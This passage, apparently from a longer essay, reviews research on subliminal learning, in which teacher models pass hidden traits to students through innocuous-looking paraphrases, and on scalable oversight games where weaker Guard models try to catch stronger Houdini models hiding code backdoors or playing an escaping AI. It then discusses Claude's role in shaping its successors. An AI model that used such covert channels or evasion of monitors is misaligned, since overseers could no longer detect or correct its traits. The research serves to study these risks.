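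If one model writes the training material for the next, somebody can inspect the material before using it, but they find nothing wrong in cases of *subliminal learning*. A *teacher* model with some trait produces text unrelated to that trait, and a *student* model picks up the trait by training on the text. In the first experiments, the text was lists of numbers.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried this with ordinary sentences. They told a copy of the language model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second language model rejected paraphrases that changed the original meaning, and a filter removed any that contained words connected with dolphins. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions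 about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained a further copy on paraphrases from a model that had not been given a favourite animal.

Gisler and colleagues did the same for four other animals. They also had the teachers that favoured dolphins and eagles paraphrase sentences insulting those animals, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often each teacher's students named its favourite animal than the neutral teacher's students did.

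| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Insults to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (may be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, but for those two it was about as strong even when the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference. A further check found that the teachers had softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases.

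Suppose one version in an endorsement chain is a language model that correctly reports its own bias toward tidy moral theories. It could write training material that warns its successor against such theories but still passes on the bias through its choice of words. A careful reader would approve of the material. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats subliminal learning as one case of "covert influence", in which a human reader or a language model acting as judge finds little or no trace of the bias in the training data.

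Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on lists of numbers and attributed the effect to LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* sets how much it can learn. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

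The effect of training also depended on the student's *system prompt*, the short text a language model usually receives before a conversation, which might give its name and describe it as a helpful assistant. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt.

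It isn't clear whether this explains the results with paraphrases, because Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method. The dependence on the prompt also makes the trait easy to miss. An examiner who tested the student without a system prompt would have seen 12.9% and might well have passed it as normal.

Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of where training data came from and testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits. Both are feasible in an endorsement chain that keeps records, though people can only test for traits they have thought of. Choosing a successor of a different kind might also help, because the clearest evidence for subliminal learning comes from cases where the teacher and student are the same model, and the evidence for other cases is mixed.

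### Weak judges and strong candidates

The case for asking more than once depends on judges who can assess candidates who are slightly better than the judges themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a similar ability using games in which one side, the *Guard*, tries to catch misbehaviour and the other, the *Houdini*, tries to get away with it. They rated the models with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that partly reflects which answers people prefer.

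They then estimated how often a weak Guard could keep control of a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability by working up to it in the best number of steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step.

| Game | What happens | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two Houdinis argue opposite sides and a Guard picks the correct one | 51.7% |
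| Mafia | A Houdini hides among five Guards, who try to vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A Houdini hides a fault in a program and a Guard inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape and a Guard tries to stop it | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, though it is much higher than the others. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows.

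Engels and colleagues had pairs of models play single games, fitted lines to the results, and calculated the chance that every step in a series would succeed. Nobody ran a full series. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the gap between the two models is smaller, but it also adds chances to fail.

Which of these matters more depends on whether a Guard has an advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. In the simplest case, both sides get better at the game equally fast as their general ability rises. For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

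| Number of steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |

Without an advantage, each extra step makes failure more likely. With an advantage, two steps are slightly better than one, but four are worse than two. Extra steps help more when the gap is larger. If both the gap and the advantage are 800 points, success rises from 50% with one step to 88% with five.

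A long series of small replacements is safer than one big replacement only if judges are clearly better at spotting a bad candidate than equally able candidates are at hiding their faults. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis, and the best number of steps rose with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdinis more, and a single step was best for large gaps. The stronger Houdinis did better there because they were more likely to write a fault that worked, not because they hid it better.

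A candidate judge whose disastrous opinion will only matter ten rounds later seems more like a program with a hidden fault than a speaker in a debate. If so, splitting the chain into many steps may not protect it. But the hidden faults in this experiment were simple and often obvious to people, and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to. A model that had learned to deceive might behave quite differently.

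The calculation also counts the stronger model as trustworthy as soon as the Guard wins, which is generous because catching a bad candidate doesn't produce a good one. In an endorsement chain, the search would have to continue, and it might turn up a siren. Engels and colleagues also point out that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or fade.

### How Claude helps to shape its successors

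Developers already use language models to help make later ones. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the values and behaviour it wants them to have. Fortune (2026) reports that during training, a model criticises and revises its own responses using these principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic also uses the document to produce artificial training data and to rank responses.

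*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and according to Enterprise AI World, Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for input. This means a model comments on a document that will help to form its successors, which is a little like one step of an endorsement chain.

People led the writing of the constitution, with advice from the models. The online edition lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as the main writers. Askell wrote most of the text, while Carlsmith, the philosopher who imagined himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, wrote significant parts and had a central role in revising it. Unlike a version in an endorsement chain, Claude doesn't have the final say, because Anthropic can listen to its answer and do something else.

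The constitution is also meant to keep people able to overrule the models. The first item in Anthropic's summary is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI "during the current phase of development". In a seed, this condition would be temporary, and somebody would have to decide when it no longer applied. Under Rawls's rule about interested judges, that shouldn't be a model that would gain freedom from the decision, or a company that would save money by supervising less.

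Anthropic hopes that future models will look back on the constitution as an honest and sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation. Their approval would be welcome but hard to interpret, like a brainwashed volunteer's, because a model trained on a document may approve of it as a result of the training. Anthropic could learn more from models trained on different constitutions, or on none, and from seeing which passages they all criticise. If older Claude models write some of the synthetic training data, subliminal learning might also pass on traits that nobody would find by reading the constitution or the data.

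Claude does a large share of the technical work as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has outlined: progress might stall, AI might make the work far more efficient while people keep control of its direction, or AI systems might take over the whole job of improving themselves. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path.

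A review bottleneck gives a company a reason to let models review code too, simply because people are slow. That would be a handover without an endorsement, unless somebody had first considered whether the model was the better reviewer. Engineers can test this fairly easily for code by planting known faults, as in Backdoor Code, and counting how many the people and the model each catch. Planting a known fault in a constitution is much harder, because people first have to agree on what would count as a fault.
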